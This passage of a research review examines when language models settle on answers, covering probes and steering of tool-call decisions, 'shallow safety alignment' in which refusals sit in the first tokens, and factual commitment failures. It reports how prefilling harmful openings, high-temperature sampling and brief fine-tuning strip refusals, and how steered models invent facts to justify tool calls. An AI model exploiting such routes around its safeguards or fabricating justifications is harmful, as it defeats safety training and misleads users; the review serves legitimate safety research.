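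| Model and benchmark | Call removed | Call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true/false task, and no decision flipped, so the original direction has something specific to do with tool calls. But the steering continued while the model wrote, as in the experiments by Cox and colleagues, and the results for Qwen3-4B without reasoning suggest that this matters. If the steering worked by overwriting a decision the model had made by the end of the prompt, flips should be about as common with reasoning switched off. They were rarer in all four comparisons, and less than half as common on When2Call.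 A longer response gives the steering more tokens to act on, so some of the flips may well have happened during the reasoning.

After steering flips a decision, the model's reasoning often justifies the new one. One user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available function set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it noted the same limitation but concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Another user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a function for finding one. When steered away from calling it, the model reasoned at length about whether the function also needed the state's name, then told the user that the request was incomplete. In a similar case, the model wrote more than three times as much reasoning about whether a weather function would accept the Mexican state of Quintana Roo, but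 made the same call as it had without steering.

To see how common this was, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each steered response with the original. The two judges agreed on 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen3-4B add a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of those, they found that the model had invented facts, values or user intentions to justify the call. They seldom found this when steering removed a call. In those cases, the model usually hedged and re-examined the question, or argued first for one action and then for the other.

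These counts may be biased because the judges knew which response the researchers had steered and in which direction. The task also made invention likely. Models often don't call a tool because none fits or because the user hasn't supplied a required value, so a model that calls one anyway will usually have to make something up. The prime questions forced invention in the same way. The inventions show that the models tend to support whatever action they end up taking, but we can't tell from them when a model chose that action.

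### Timing the moment an answer becomes stable

A more direct way to time a decision is to follow the model's own probabilities as it writes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues do this with δ, the log-probability of a "yes" verdict minus that of a "no" verdict. At each point, they give the model its text so far followed by a complete verdict such as "Verdict: yes", and add up the log-probabilities of the verdict's tokens:

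S(verdict | text so far) = Σ ln P(tokenₜ | text so far, earlier tokens of the verdict)

If several wordings count as "yes", Zhang, Chen and colleagues add their probabilities before taking the logarithm. Since δ comes directly from the probabilities the model would use to write the verdict, nobody has to train a probe or interpret its output. But δ depends on the chosen wordings, so they don't treat it as a measure of what the model believes in general.

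In the main task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in a five-line form to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. It wrote two partial sums, the total, "even" or "odd", and finally the verdict. The verdict appeared after about 43 tokens, and δ had settled on it an average of 17.4 tokens earlier, so the answer became stable about 26 tokens into the response, long after the first word.

Even a strong preference at the start of the response had little to do with the model's eventual answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried a simple rule that counts the model as committed as soon as δ is large and has kept the same sign over the last three available positions. On the parity task, the rule's condition was met almost immediately, but the answer the model favoured at that point matched its final one in only 52% of cases. On average, δ changed sign about four times before the verdict.

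A second task, deciding whether the sum of one pair of numbers exceeded that of another, fits the second view much better. On this task, δ settled an average of 31.1 tokens before the verdict, only about five tokens into the response, and the simple rule picked the final answer 95% of the time. Perhaps the model could often identify the larger sum without writing out the additions. This was also the only main task on which the model made mistakes. It got 10 of 64 questions wrong, and in 8 of those δ had settled on the wrong answer before the model wrote it.

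With stricter templates, the average lead fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens on the parity tasks and to 13.7 on the comparison task. A lead of three or four tokens may not mean much, because in the original template the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line just before the verdict. If the stricter templates keep that line, δ may settle only after the model has written that word, which already gives the answer.

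Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried steering, but only at the latest position in the text. The strongest push moved δ the intended way in 68% of cases, but by an average of only 0.115, compared with a typical margin of about 2.58 between the answers. It changed the favoured answer in 1.6% of cases and, in a small test on full responses, changed no final answers. The steering strengths aren't comparable with those in the other two studies, but the result is some further reason to suspect that much of the effect in those studies comes from steering at every token.

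### A cue or a decision

A probe that predicts an answer may be detecting features of the question that will later lead the model to that answer. Suppose the activations encode the fact that a sentence set in 1945 mentions an iPhone. A probe could then predict "yes, this is an anachronism" even if the model had not yet computed that answer. This would also explain how a probe can predict mistakes, since the activations encode misleading cues too. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the general point that a probe can succeed by reconstructing its target from information in the prompt.

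Cox and colleagues partly accept this reading. When they looked at which vocabulary words their probe directions most favour, these tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" on the Anachronisms task. They suggest that the probe detects a concept like implausibility, and think it reasonable to call that a pre-committed answer when the concept is enough to determine what the model will say. The difference between detecting a concept and choosing an answer may have little practical effect on easy questions, but it matters more when the model still has work to do after detecting the cue.

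A useful control is to train a classifier on the text of the question alone and see how much the activations add. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues report one. This control is especially important for the tool experiments, because an empty list of tools already reveals the decision. The BFCL questions also come from two collections, one of solvable requests and one of requests that no available tool fits, so any difference in style between the collections would make the decision easier for a probe to predict. *Why2Speak* (2026) includes this control for models that choose whether to act or abstain. The text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.631, and probes did no better, within the margin of error, through the first three-quarters of the reasoning.

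Probes applied later in a response have another problem. Just before a model names a possible answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name, whether or not it becomes the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) measures this effect in Qwen3.5-4B, using synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to read the final answer at the same points, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance.

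At the end of the prompt, Han and colleagues' probe could not read the final answer to these puzzles at all, although the model went on to get 98.7% of them right. In the model's conclusion, the probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the answer appeared and reached 85.7% one token before it. So the near-perfect readings at the end of the reasoning in the tool experiments may partly reflect what the model was about to write. This objection applies less to the readings taken before the reasoning. Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B, where the final answers to general-knowledge exam questions were easier to read during the reasoning than the next option the model would mention. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they can't say which change made the difference.

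### How firmly the model holds its early answer

Even if a model has an answer before it reasons, its written reasoning may change that answer. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed at most 20% of its answers, which suggests that it could usually do without the reasoning. They then had GPT-5 make small edits to the original reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On Anachronisms, the probes had predicted the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach them. The edits still flipped between 52% and 78% of those answers, depending on the model.

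On the social questions, where the probes did just as well, the same treatment flipped only 10% to 38%. So how easily a probe can read an answer is a poor guide to how firmly the model will hold it. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as held "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them. That is weaker than commitment, which requires that the final answer rarely changes however the model continues. But a model might seldom write such misleading reasoning unprompted, in which case its early answer would still nearly always be its final one in normal use.

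A small study of one question suggests that models sometimes overturn an early leaning on their own. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo then used another language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read which way Qwen3-8B was leaning just before it gave its recommendation. The reading was "walk" in 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking and in 5 of 6 that recommended driving, compared with 17% for unrelated text. In those five, the reading may reflect a default that the model had overridden, or just the short distance mentioned in the question. The method is also sensitive to how the second model is questioned. When Jo tested it on activations that included the written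 recommendation to walk, it recovered "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between the two options, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer Qwen3-8B would give.

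## Third view: chat training put the behaviour in the opening words

Developers train a chat model to open its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal. On the third view, this training leaves most of what follows the opening as it was in the base model. That would explain why a model that normally refuses such a request often helps once its reply has begun some other way. The second view, which places the decision in the model's activations before it writes a word, doesn't explain this.

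Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for this view in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which introduced the term "shallow safety alignment". They call a model's alignment deep if the model can recover from a harmful start. They studied Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B because they thought these models' safety training came closest to that of the leading commercial models. Both models are now outdated, and the rates below describe models of their generation.

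The test set was HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 Turbo scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. On these requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's chat version opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 50 requests from another benchmark. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

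Refusals still have recognisable openings in 2026. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including some from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families. Their method starts the model's most likely reply and abandons it as soon as the text no longer fits a list of known refusal openings, some learned separately for each model. It abandoned at least 98.1% of the replies that were not refusals, so very few of these began like refusals.

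However, a model could begin every refusal with the same words and still be able to refuse at any later point, so a uniform opening doesn't mean that its safety is shallow. To find out whether it is, an experimenter has to test what the model does after a different opening.

### Suppressing only the first token

The product rule shows how a shallow model could pass an ordinary safety test. For a request x and a harmful answer h, with first token h₁:

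P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. A second model that gives the first token probability 0.03 and the rest probability 0.03 also produces the whole answer with probability 0.0009. The two models look equally safe to a tester who sends the request and reads the reply. But if the harmful first token is already in place, the first model completes the answer 90% of the time and the second 3% of the time.

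Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0 and the rest of the answer, given that token, has probability 1. The model would never give the harmful answer on its own, even though training had changed only the probability of the first token.

### A base model with a refusal opening

If a base model could already finish a refusal, safety training would only need to change the opening. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving various refusal openings to the base versions of both models, which had received no safety training. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

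| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the chat versions gave harmful replies 0% of the time (Llama) and 2.1% of the time (Gemma). The base models gave harmful replies about as rarely when their answers began with the most explicit refusal. This result fits the first view too, since a base model learns from ordinary writing that a refusal is seldom followed by the refused help. The base models gave many more harmful replies when the opening was only "I apologize", perhaps because an apology can introduce something other than a refusal.

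The scoring probably makes the base models look somewhat better than they were. A rambling reply that neither helped nor refused would not have scored 5, so a low rate doesn't mean that the base models wrote good refusals. The experiment also didn't test whether a model can recognise which requests to refuse, because the researchers supplied the refusal. A chat model has to recognise those requests itself, so even the shallowest safety training must teach it to choose its first words based on something about the request.

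In a variant of their method, Howard and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's most likely reply would be a refusal. When the probe was confident, they followed its prediction without reading any of the reply, and they sorted requests about as accurately as with the original method. A refusal can therefore be nearly settled before the model writes anything, as the second view holds, even if training changed little beyond the words that express the refusal, as the third view holds.

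### Measuring the change token by token

The base-model experiment shows that the shortcut exists. To find out whether the chat models use it, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model at every position of a harmful answer. They first paired the 330 requests with harmful answers, which they generated with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training they had undone. Both the chat model and the base model then read the same request x and the same answer y, and at each position k the researchers computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token. *SAVeR²* (2026), a later paper on safety training, writes out the average over a dataset:

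KL(k) = (1/N) × Σ D( P_chat(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

Here D is the KL divergence, and the sum runs over the N request-answer pairs available at position k. At the first position the models' input is only the request, but at the twentieth it also includes nineteen tokens of a harmful answer, which the chat model would almost never have generated itself.

A divergence near zero late in the answer means the chat model would continue it almost exactly as its base model would. As an invented example, suppose the chat model gives the next harmful token a probability of 0.78 and the base model gives it 0.80. If all other tokens are treated as one, the divergence is about 0.001.

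For both Llama and Gemma, the measured divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had mostly affected the opening, and that the models probably did rely on the shortcut.

KL divergence measures only how much the predictions changed. A chat model also differs from its base model in politeness, formatting and other ways that affect how a reply begins, so the high values at the start can't all come from safety training. The low values later on are better evidence for the third view. If training had taught the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, it should have moved some probability from the next harmful word to a refusal, and the divergence should have stayed high.

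### The same pattern in ordinary answers

Researchers had already seen a similar pattern in replies that had little to do with safety. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied what chat training changes in general. Earlier that year, other researchers had produced a good chat model from only 1,000 training examples and had proposed that such training mainly teaches a format for talking to users. Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence of this in three pairs of 7B models: Llama-2 with its chat version, Llama-2 with Vicuna (a chat model other developers built on it), and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct.

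The researchers had the chat model write a reply by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same text so far and checked how it ranked the chat model's chosen token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and in 92.2% the token was in the base model's top three. They reported that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in the three model pairs, slightly less than the 7.8% those averages imply.

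In one example, Llama-2's chat version answers a question about a dog breed. "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the dog's weight and length are at unshifted positions, meaning the base model would have picked the same words. Across the examples, the shifted tokens were often words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or words used to refuse, such as "cannot" and "sorry".

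Lin and colleagues also found that the differences shrink as a reply gets longer. At later positions, the KL divergence was lower and the base model gave a higher probability to the token the chat model chose, in places almost 1 by the end. The chosen token ranked, on average, among the base model's top five from shortly after the fifth token. They then showed that a base model could come close to a chat model, or match it, without further training if its prompt contained instructions and as few as three well-written sample answers.

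The two sets of measurements used different text. Lin and colleagues compared the models on the chat model's own replies. The gap should shrink on such text whatever the training did, because the base model can infer from a few sentences of a polite answer what kind of document it is continuing. Qi and colleagues, who cite the earlier work, used harmful answers, where a safe model should differ from its base model at every position. The fall in divergence is therefore better evidence about safety on harmful answers than on ordinary text.

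These findings are harder to apply to factual errors. Even though most of the facts come from the base model, chat training can cause an error by shifting a small share of tokens, because some tokens matter more than others. In a 100-token reply to one of the prime questions, chat training could have changed only the opening "No", which made the rest wrong, while the other 99 tokens were exactly what the base model would have written after that opening. Training could also have taught the model to give its verdict first. Lin and colleagues did not separate verdicts from other tokens, so their averages can't show whether chat training caused openings like GPT-4's "No" to 9677.

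### Replies that don't open with a refusal

If safety training changed little after the opening, a chat model should give many more harmful replies when its response begins differently. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the first tokens of harmful answers they had generated. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens prefilled, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty.

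Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, which fits the shape of the KL curve. After that the rate levelled off well below 100%. Even after forty tokens of a harmful answer, about 43% of the replies scored less than 5 for harm. In some of these the model may have returned to a refusal, and in others it may have continued with an answer that the judge rated less serious. The base model's harmful rate was 68.6% with no opening supplied, so the chat model probably kept some restraint beyond its first words. The definition of shallow alignment allows for this, since it requires only that most of the change be in the opening.

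The consistency view also predicts this rise. A model that had learned to refuse equally well at every position might still continue an answer to stay consistent with the text it had started. So the prefilling experiment alone can't show that the weakness comes from where training changed the model. It supports the third view only together with the KL measurements, which showed little change at the positions where the model failed to stop.

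A model can also miss its usual refusal by chance when it samples its reply, which is how Qi and colleagues explain earlier reports of harmful sampled replies. Howard and colleagues found that this still happens in newer models. At a temperature of 2, far above normal settings, their seven models repeated an average of 91.9% of the refusals they had given under greedy decoding. In ten attempts at each request they had refused, the models gave at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal for between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests, depending on the model. However, a high temperature affects every token, so these figures don't show how many refusals failed at the first word.

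Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report in *Any-Depth Alignment* that newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, also refuse far less often once a harmful answer is under way.

### What fine-tuning undoes

The third view would explain why further training can remove a chat model's refusals very quickly. When a model trains on an example, its loss at each token is −ln P(token), so the tokens it considered least likely contribute most. For the shallow model in the invented example above, the loss is −ln 0.001, or 6.9, on the first token of a harmful answer and −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, on the rest of the answer combined. Training therefore mostly pushes up the probability of the first token. If it raised that probability to 0.9 and changed nothing else, the probability of the whole harmful answer would rise from 0.0009 to 0.81.

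Qi and colleagues observed this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful examples. The loss was highest at the first few positions, as was the gradient, which determines how much each token changes the model's parameters. The fine-tuned model's predictions also differed most from the original's at these positions, as measured by KL divergence. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the predictions, much stronger at the first five positions than elsewhere, the final rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%.

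Harmless training data can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two ordinary tasks, summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. After ten updates, its share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.1% with the summaries and 13.6% with the queries. More than 600 updates later, the rates were only slightly higher, at 25.5% and 14.9%. Most of the increase therefore came in the first ten updates, when the gradients at the first positions were largest.

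None of these examples contained anything harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to begin its helpful replies with a friendly phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new examples went straight to the summary or the query. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that because the model gave its friendly opening a high probability, training on these examples made large corrections to its first tokens, which also disrupted its refusals.

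When the researchers began training with smaller updates and increased them gradually over the first ten updates, the final harmful rates were only 3.8% for the summaries and 3.3% for the queries, as we would expect if oversized early corrections caused most of the damage. The rate for Gemma's chat version rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% and 2.8% on the same two tasks. The researchers used a learning rate only a quarter as high for Gemma, so this may be another sign that the size of the updates matters, or Gemma's refusals may have been sturdier. Either way, they showed the side effect clearly in only one of their two models.

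### Why training would stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues give one reason for each of the two usual stages of chat training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate responses that people have written. Someone writing an example refusal will refuse at once. Hardly anyone would write half of a harmful answer and then decline to finish it, so the training data contains almost no examples of stopping partway. Zhang, Press and colleagues make a similar point about factual errors, which writers correct before anyone reads the text.

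In the second stage, the model writes its own responses and training rewards the better ones. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces harmful openings, so training has few of them to penalise. If a harmful first token has probability 0.001, about 10 of every 10,000 responses to dangerous requests will begin with it, and only those 10 can teach the model what to do after such an opening.

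Gu and colleagues add that developers usually penalise a model during this stage for moving too far from where it started, and they think this encourages small changes to the first few tokens. The base-model experiment shows why such changes would keep the penalty small. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the model needs little further training to complete the refusal, so most of the penalty comes from the first few words.

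But this explains less well why the model still continues a harmful answer once it has started one. In reinforcement learning, the penalty is an average over the responses that the model actually writes. If only one in a thousand begins harmfully, changing what follows that beginning adds very little to the penalty. It also adds very little to the reward, so training does little to teach the model to recover from a start it rarely makes. This is the second reason that Qi and colleagues give.

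Both reasons are plausible, but neither group could check them against the training because Meta has not published the data and procedure it used to make Llama-2 safe. The researchers had to infer from the finished model what training had rewarded. Later theories, including those in Bach, Nguyen and colleagues' *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), trace the pattern to weaker training signals at later positions.

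### Per-token measurements since 2025

Qi and colleagues tested two model families at the 7B size, mostly on a single benchmark of 330 requests. Other researchers have since taken per-token measurements on newer models. Repeating the original comparison requires token probabilities from both a chat model and its base model, so in practice outsiders can do it only with open models.

Bach and colleagues came closest to repeating this comparison, using the chat and base versions of a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on requests from the same benchmark. The KL divergence between the two versions again fell, from about 1.8 at the early positions to about 0.5 at the later ones. Since 0.5 is still well above zero, training did change the model's later predictions. We can't tell from this figure whether those changes made harmful continuations less likely or only affected matters such as style and punctuation.

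Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, made a different comparison with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model. They gave a safety instruction to one of two copies of the model. Both copies then read the responses that the copy without the instruction had written to 500 harmful requests. The divergence between their predictions rose sharply within the first ten tokens and fell after the thirtieth. It was especially large for words that begin a compliant reply, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and for some formatting marks. Since the two copies were otherwise identical, the comparison can't show what training changed, but it suggests that an instruction to be safe also acts mainly near the start of the response.

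The evidence from reinforcement learning on mathematics is more mixed. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B's predictions before and after two kinds of this training, measuring the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions after one kind and more than 98% after the other. On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a response, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end. But individual responses varied a great deal, with large differences at scattered points throughout.

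When Meng and colleagues let the base model write a solution but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, its performance gradually rose towards that of the trained model. In the reverse experiment, a similarly small number of tokens from the base model wiped out the gains from training. A few changed tokens can therefore have a large effect in mathematics too, but they don't all come in the opening. Imitation training on the same base model altered many more positions across the whole response, though here too the change was greater near the start.

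Early changes also appear in diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a response in various orders. *A2D* (2025) adapts the KL measurement to these models by following the order in which they fill in tokens. In every order tested, the divergence between the safety-trained and base models again fell during generation. This suggests that safety training most affects the tokens a model fills in first, wherever they appear in the text.

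Training can also put the largest change later than the opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that has to assess a conversation before it writes a token that decides whether to help. The paper compares this model with a version that followed the same format without the safety training. The divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked near the deciding token and then disappeared. The largest change was no longer at the first word because the model made its decision later.

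In *SAVeR²*, where the safety training works through the model's reasoning, the divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout responses to safety-related requests. It stayed very low on general requests, so the training had not changed the model equally everywhere. High divergence late in a response shows that safety training can affect a response well beyond its opening words, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe at that point.

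## Does the model know the right answer when it opens with a wrong one?

When GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime, it may have had the right answer available, in which case its opening led it into a false answer it could have avoided. It may also have been guessing, and then it's unclear why it didn't say it was unsure.

### The probability of the right answer

The most direct check is to read the probabilities from which the model chose its first token. Most answers can start in several ways, though, so the probability of a single token can understate how likely the model was to answer correctly. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues add up the probabilities of every token that could begin a correct answer:

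P_mass(t) = Σ P(v | q, text before t), summed over the tokens v in S

Here q is the question, and S contains the first token of every answer the dataset accepts, with and without capitals and a leading space. S typically has 12 to 20 members. Building S requires knowing the correct answer, so P_mass is a research tool and can't warn a user about an error.

In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" (the start of another accepted name) 0.131 and "St" 0.115. With a few rarer variants, the correct starts totaled 0.501. But greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, so it chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, which had a probability of 0.312.

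Yeom and colleagues gave 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They marked a response wrong if it contained none of the accepted answers. They counted a wrong response as a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2 at the first token. The table shows six of the models, with percentages of all wrong responses in brackets.

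| Model | Wrong of 3,000 | Commitment failures | First token fits a correct answer | First token fits none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 372 | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 539 | 128 (6.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 663 | 114 (6.0%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 317 | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 479 | 178 (8.8%) |
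| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 610 | 170 (10.2%) |

Commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of errors across the nine models, and the share rose with model size in both families. This pattern held at every threshold the researchers tried between 0.1 and 0.4. They conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know".

Large models give the correct starts a probability of at least 0.2 far more often than small ones, and they are less likely to answer wrongly when they do. Llama 3.1 70B reached that threshold on 2,068 questions and got 780 of them (38%) wrong, while Llama 3.2 1B reached it on only 804 and got 401 (50%) wrong. Between the smallest and largest Qwen models, the share of such questions answered wrongly fell from 69% to 43%. Commitment failures still make up more of a large model's errors, mainly because it makes fewer errors on questions where it gives the correct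 starts little probability.

### First tokens that fit more than one answer

In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model's first token fit a correct answer and the response went wrong afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine. P_mass counts all the probability of "Adam" toward Adam Smith, although the model may have been about to name someone else. The probability of the full name is P("Adam") × P("Smith" | "Adam"). If, for example, a model gave "Adam" a probability of 0.6 and then gave "Smith" only 0.01, P_mass would be 0.6, but the probability of the correct name would be 0.006. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix but still include these cases in the range of 16% to 47%.

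Some of these responses may not have been wrong. In the 70B Llama model, 83% of them matched an accepted answer for the first two tokens. The paper's examples, "George Washington Carver" for George Washington and "New York Times" for New York, don't fit this group, because both contain the accepted answer and would have counted as correct under the paper's test. A response in the group must depart from the accepted answer before completing it. It could name a different person or give the right answer in a form missing from the list of accepted answers, such as a year where the list has only the full date.

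The cases where the first token fits no correct answer make up between 2.9% and 10.2% of the errors. They largely avoid the Adam problem, since the wrong answer doesn't start with a first name it shares with the correct one. The St Basil example is still not typical of large chat models, because in the 70B and 72B models a single token usually held almost all of the correct answer's probability. The wrong token was typically 1.45 times as probable as all the correct starts together in the Llama model, and 1.65 times in the Qwen model. Pooling the different spellings of each answer before choosing corrected only 2.4% and 1.8% of these cases. It corrected 5.7% and 6.7% in the base versions of the same models, where the correct answer's probability was more spread out.

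The paper's main comparison has a similar weakness. For Qwen3.5 9B, the most probable correct token had an average probability of 0.26 in these failures, against 0.78 in responses the model got right. The researchers describe the two groups as having the same amount of probability on the correct answer, but they only required at least 0.2 in each, and their appendix gives the actual totals as about 0.26 and 0.79. In the failures, the wrong token averaged 0.44. A model with these probabilities has some information about the question, but we would hardly say that it knew the answer and gave the wrong one by mistake.

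Chat training seems to make models more confident in these wrong choices. The average probability of the wrong token rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen chat models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama ones, while in the base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Yeom and colleagues call this sharpening, and it happens with correct answers too. It doesn't explain why commitment failures make up a larger share of errors in larger models, because that share also rises in Llama's base models, from 18% at 1B to 40% at 70B. At 72B, Qwen's base and chat models have almost the same share, at 42% and 41%.

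The paper reports conflicting results for answers given in a full sentence. Its main text reports that at the point where Qwen3.5 9B gave its answer in a sentence that turned out wrong, the correct answer still had an average P_mass of 0.77. An appendix on the same kind of experiment reports that the correct answer had almost no probability at any point in wrong sentences. One of these results must be mistaken unless the appendix shows an unusual selection of responses.

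### Supplying the right first token

If a model has the answer and only fails to start it, giving it the start should be enough for it to finish. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* with 16 chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The title refers to the experience of knowing a word but being unable to say it, which the word's first sound often resolves. Five of the six authors also worked on *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, so this paper isn't an independent check of that earlier work.

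They prefilled each response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue by greedy decoding. Another language model judged whether the result was correct. They excluded questions with single-token answers, because the prefill would be the whole answer. On the remaining questions, the prefill corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of the errors, depending on the model. The rate was below 40% for only the three weakest models. The prefill also made some correct answers wrong, but in Llama 3.1 70B it corrected 46.7% of the errors and changed only 4.2% of the correct answers to wrong ones.

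Starting the response for the model did not by itself improve accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the generic opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three question sets. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average. A wrong token taken from the model's likely choices lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models where the researchers tried it.

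The right first token also helped less when the model had given it a low probability. Supplying it corrected 65.5% of the errors when it had been among the model's top five choices but not the first, and 30.3% when it had ranked below the top thousand. In 7.4% of the errors, the model had already chosen the right token and still gone wrong, so supplying it could hardly help. In the earlier paper, 12% to 37% of errors began with a fitting token, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 7.4% counts only one form of each answer. The later study also used a judge that could accept unlisted wordings, so its smaller share may be another sign that the earlier scoring rejected some correct answers.

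The main difficulty is that the correct first token is also a hint. Sok and colleagues point out that someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could guess Paris without knowing the answer. To see how much of the gain came from the hint, they had the two Llama models continue from each of their own likely first tokens, and counted a question as solved if any continuation was right. Among the errors where none of those tokens could begin the reference answer, supplying the correct first token solved 40.4% for the 8B model and 44.6% for the 70B model, while the models' own continuations solved 24.8% and 22.6%.

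They argue that this advantage doesn't come from hints that give the answer away. It was about 8 points when only one answer in the dataset began with the supplied token, and between 10 and 16 points when 2 to 20 answers did. When more than 20 answers shared the token, so that it gave little information about the answer, the advantage fell to only 0.6 points for the 8B model and 1.6 for the 70B. We'd expect this drop if the information in the token matters a great deal, but the most common first tokens could also differ from the others in another way, such as belonging to harder questions.

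The researchers also tested the same errors without giving the model a hint. They sampled 16 chains of thought for each question and checked whether at least one reached the correct answer. In the 8B model, this happened for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. The figures for the 70B model were 62% and 47%. The models can therefore reach the correct answer without help for many of the corrected errors. However, a model may guess correctly in one of 16 attempts, so a single success is weak evidence that it knew the answer.

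### When a model rejects its own claim

In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false claims when Zhang, Press and colleagues asked about them separately. The separate question is usually easier than the original one, so these rejections don't show that GPT-4 knew the right answer when it opened with a wrong one. A model has to try all 25 primes up to 97 to establish by trial division that 9677 is prime, but it needs only one division to reject 13 as a factor. Rejecting 13 doesn't settle whether 9677 is prime, since 24 other primes could divide it.

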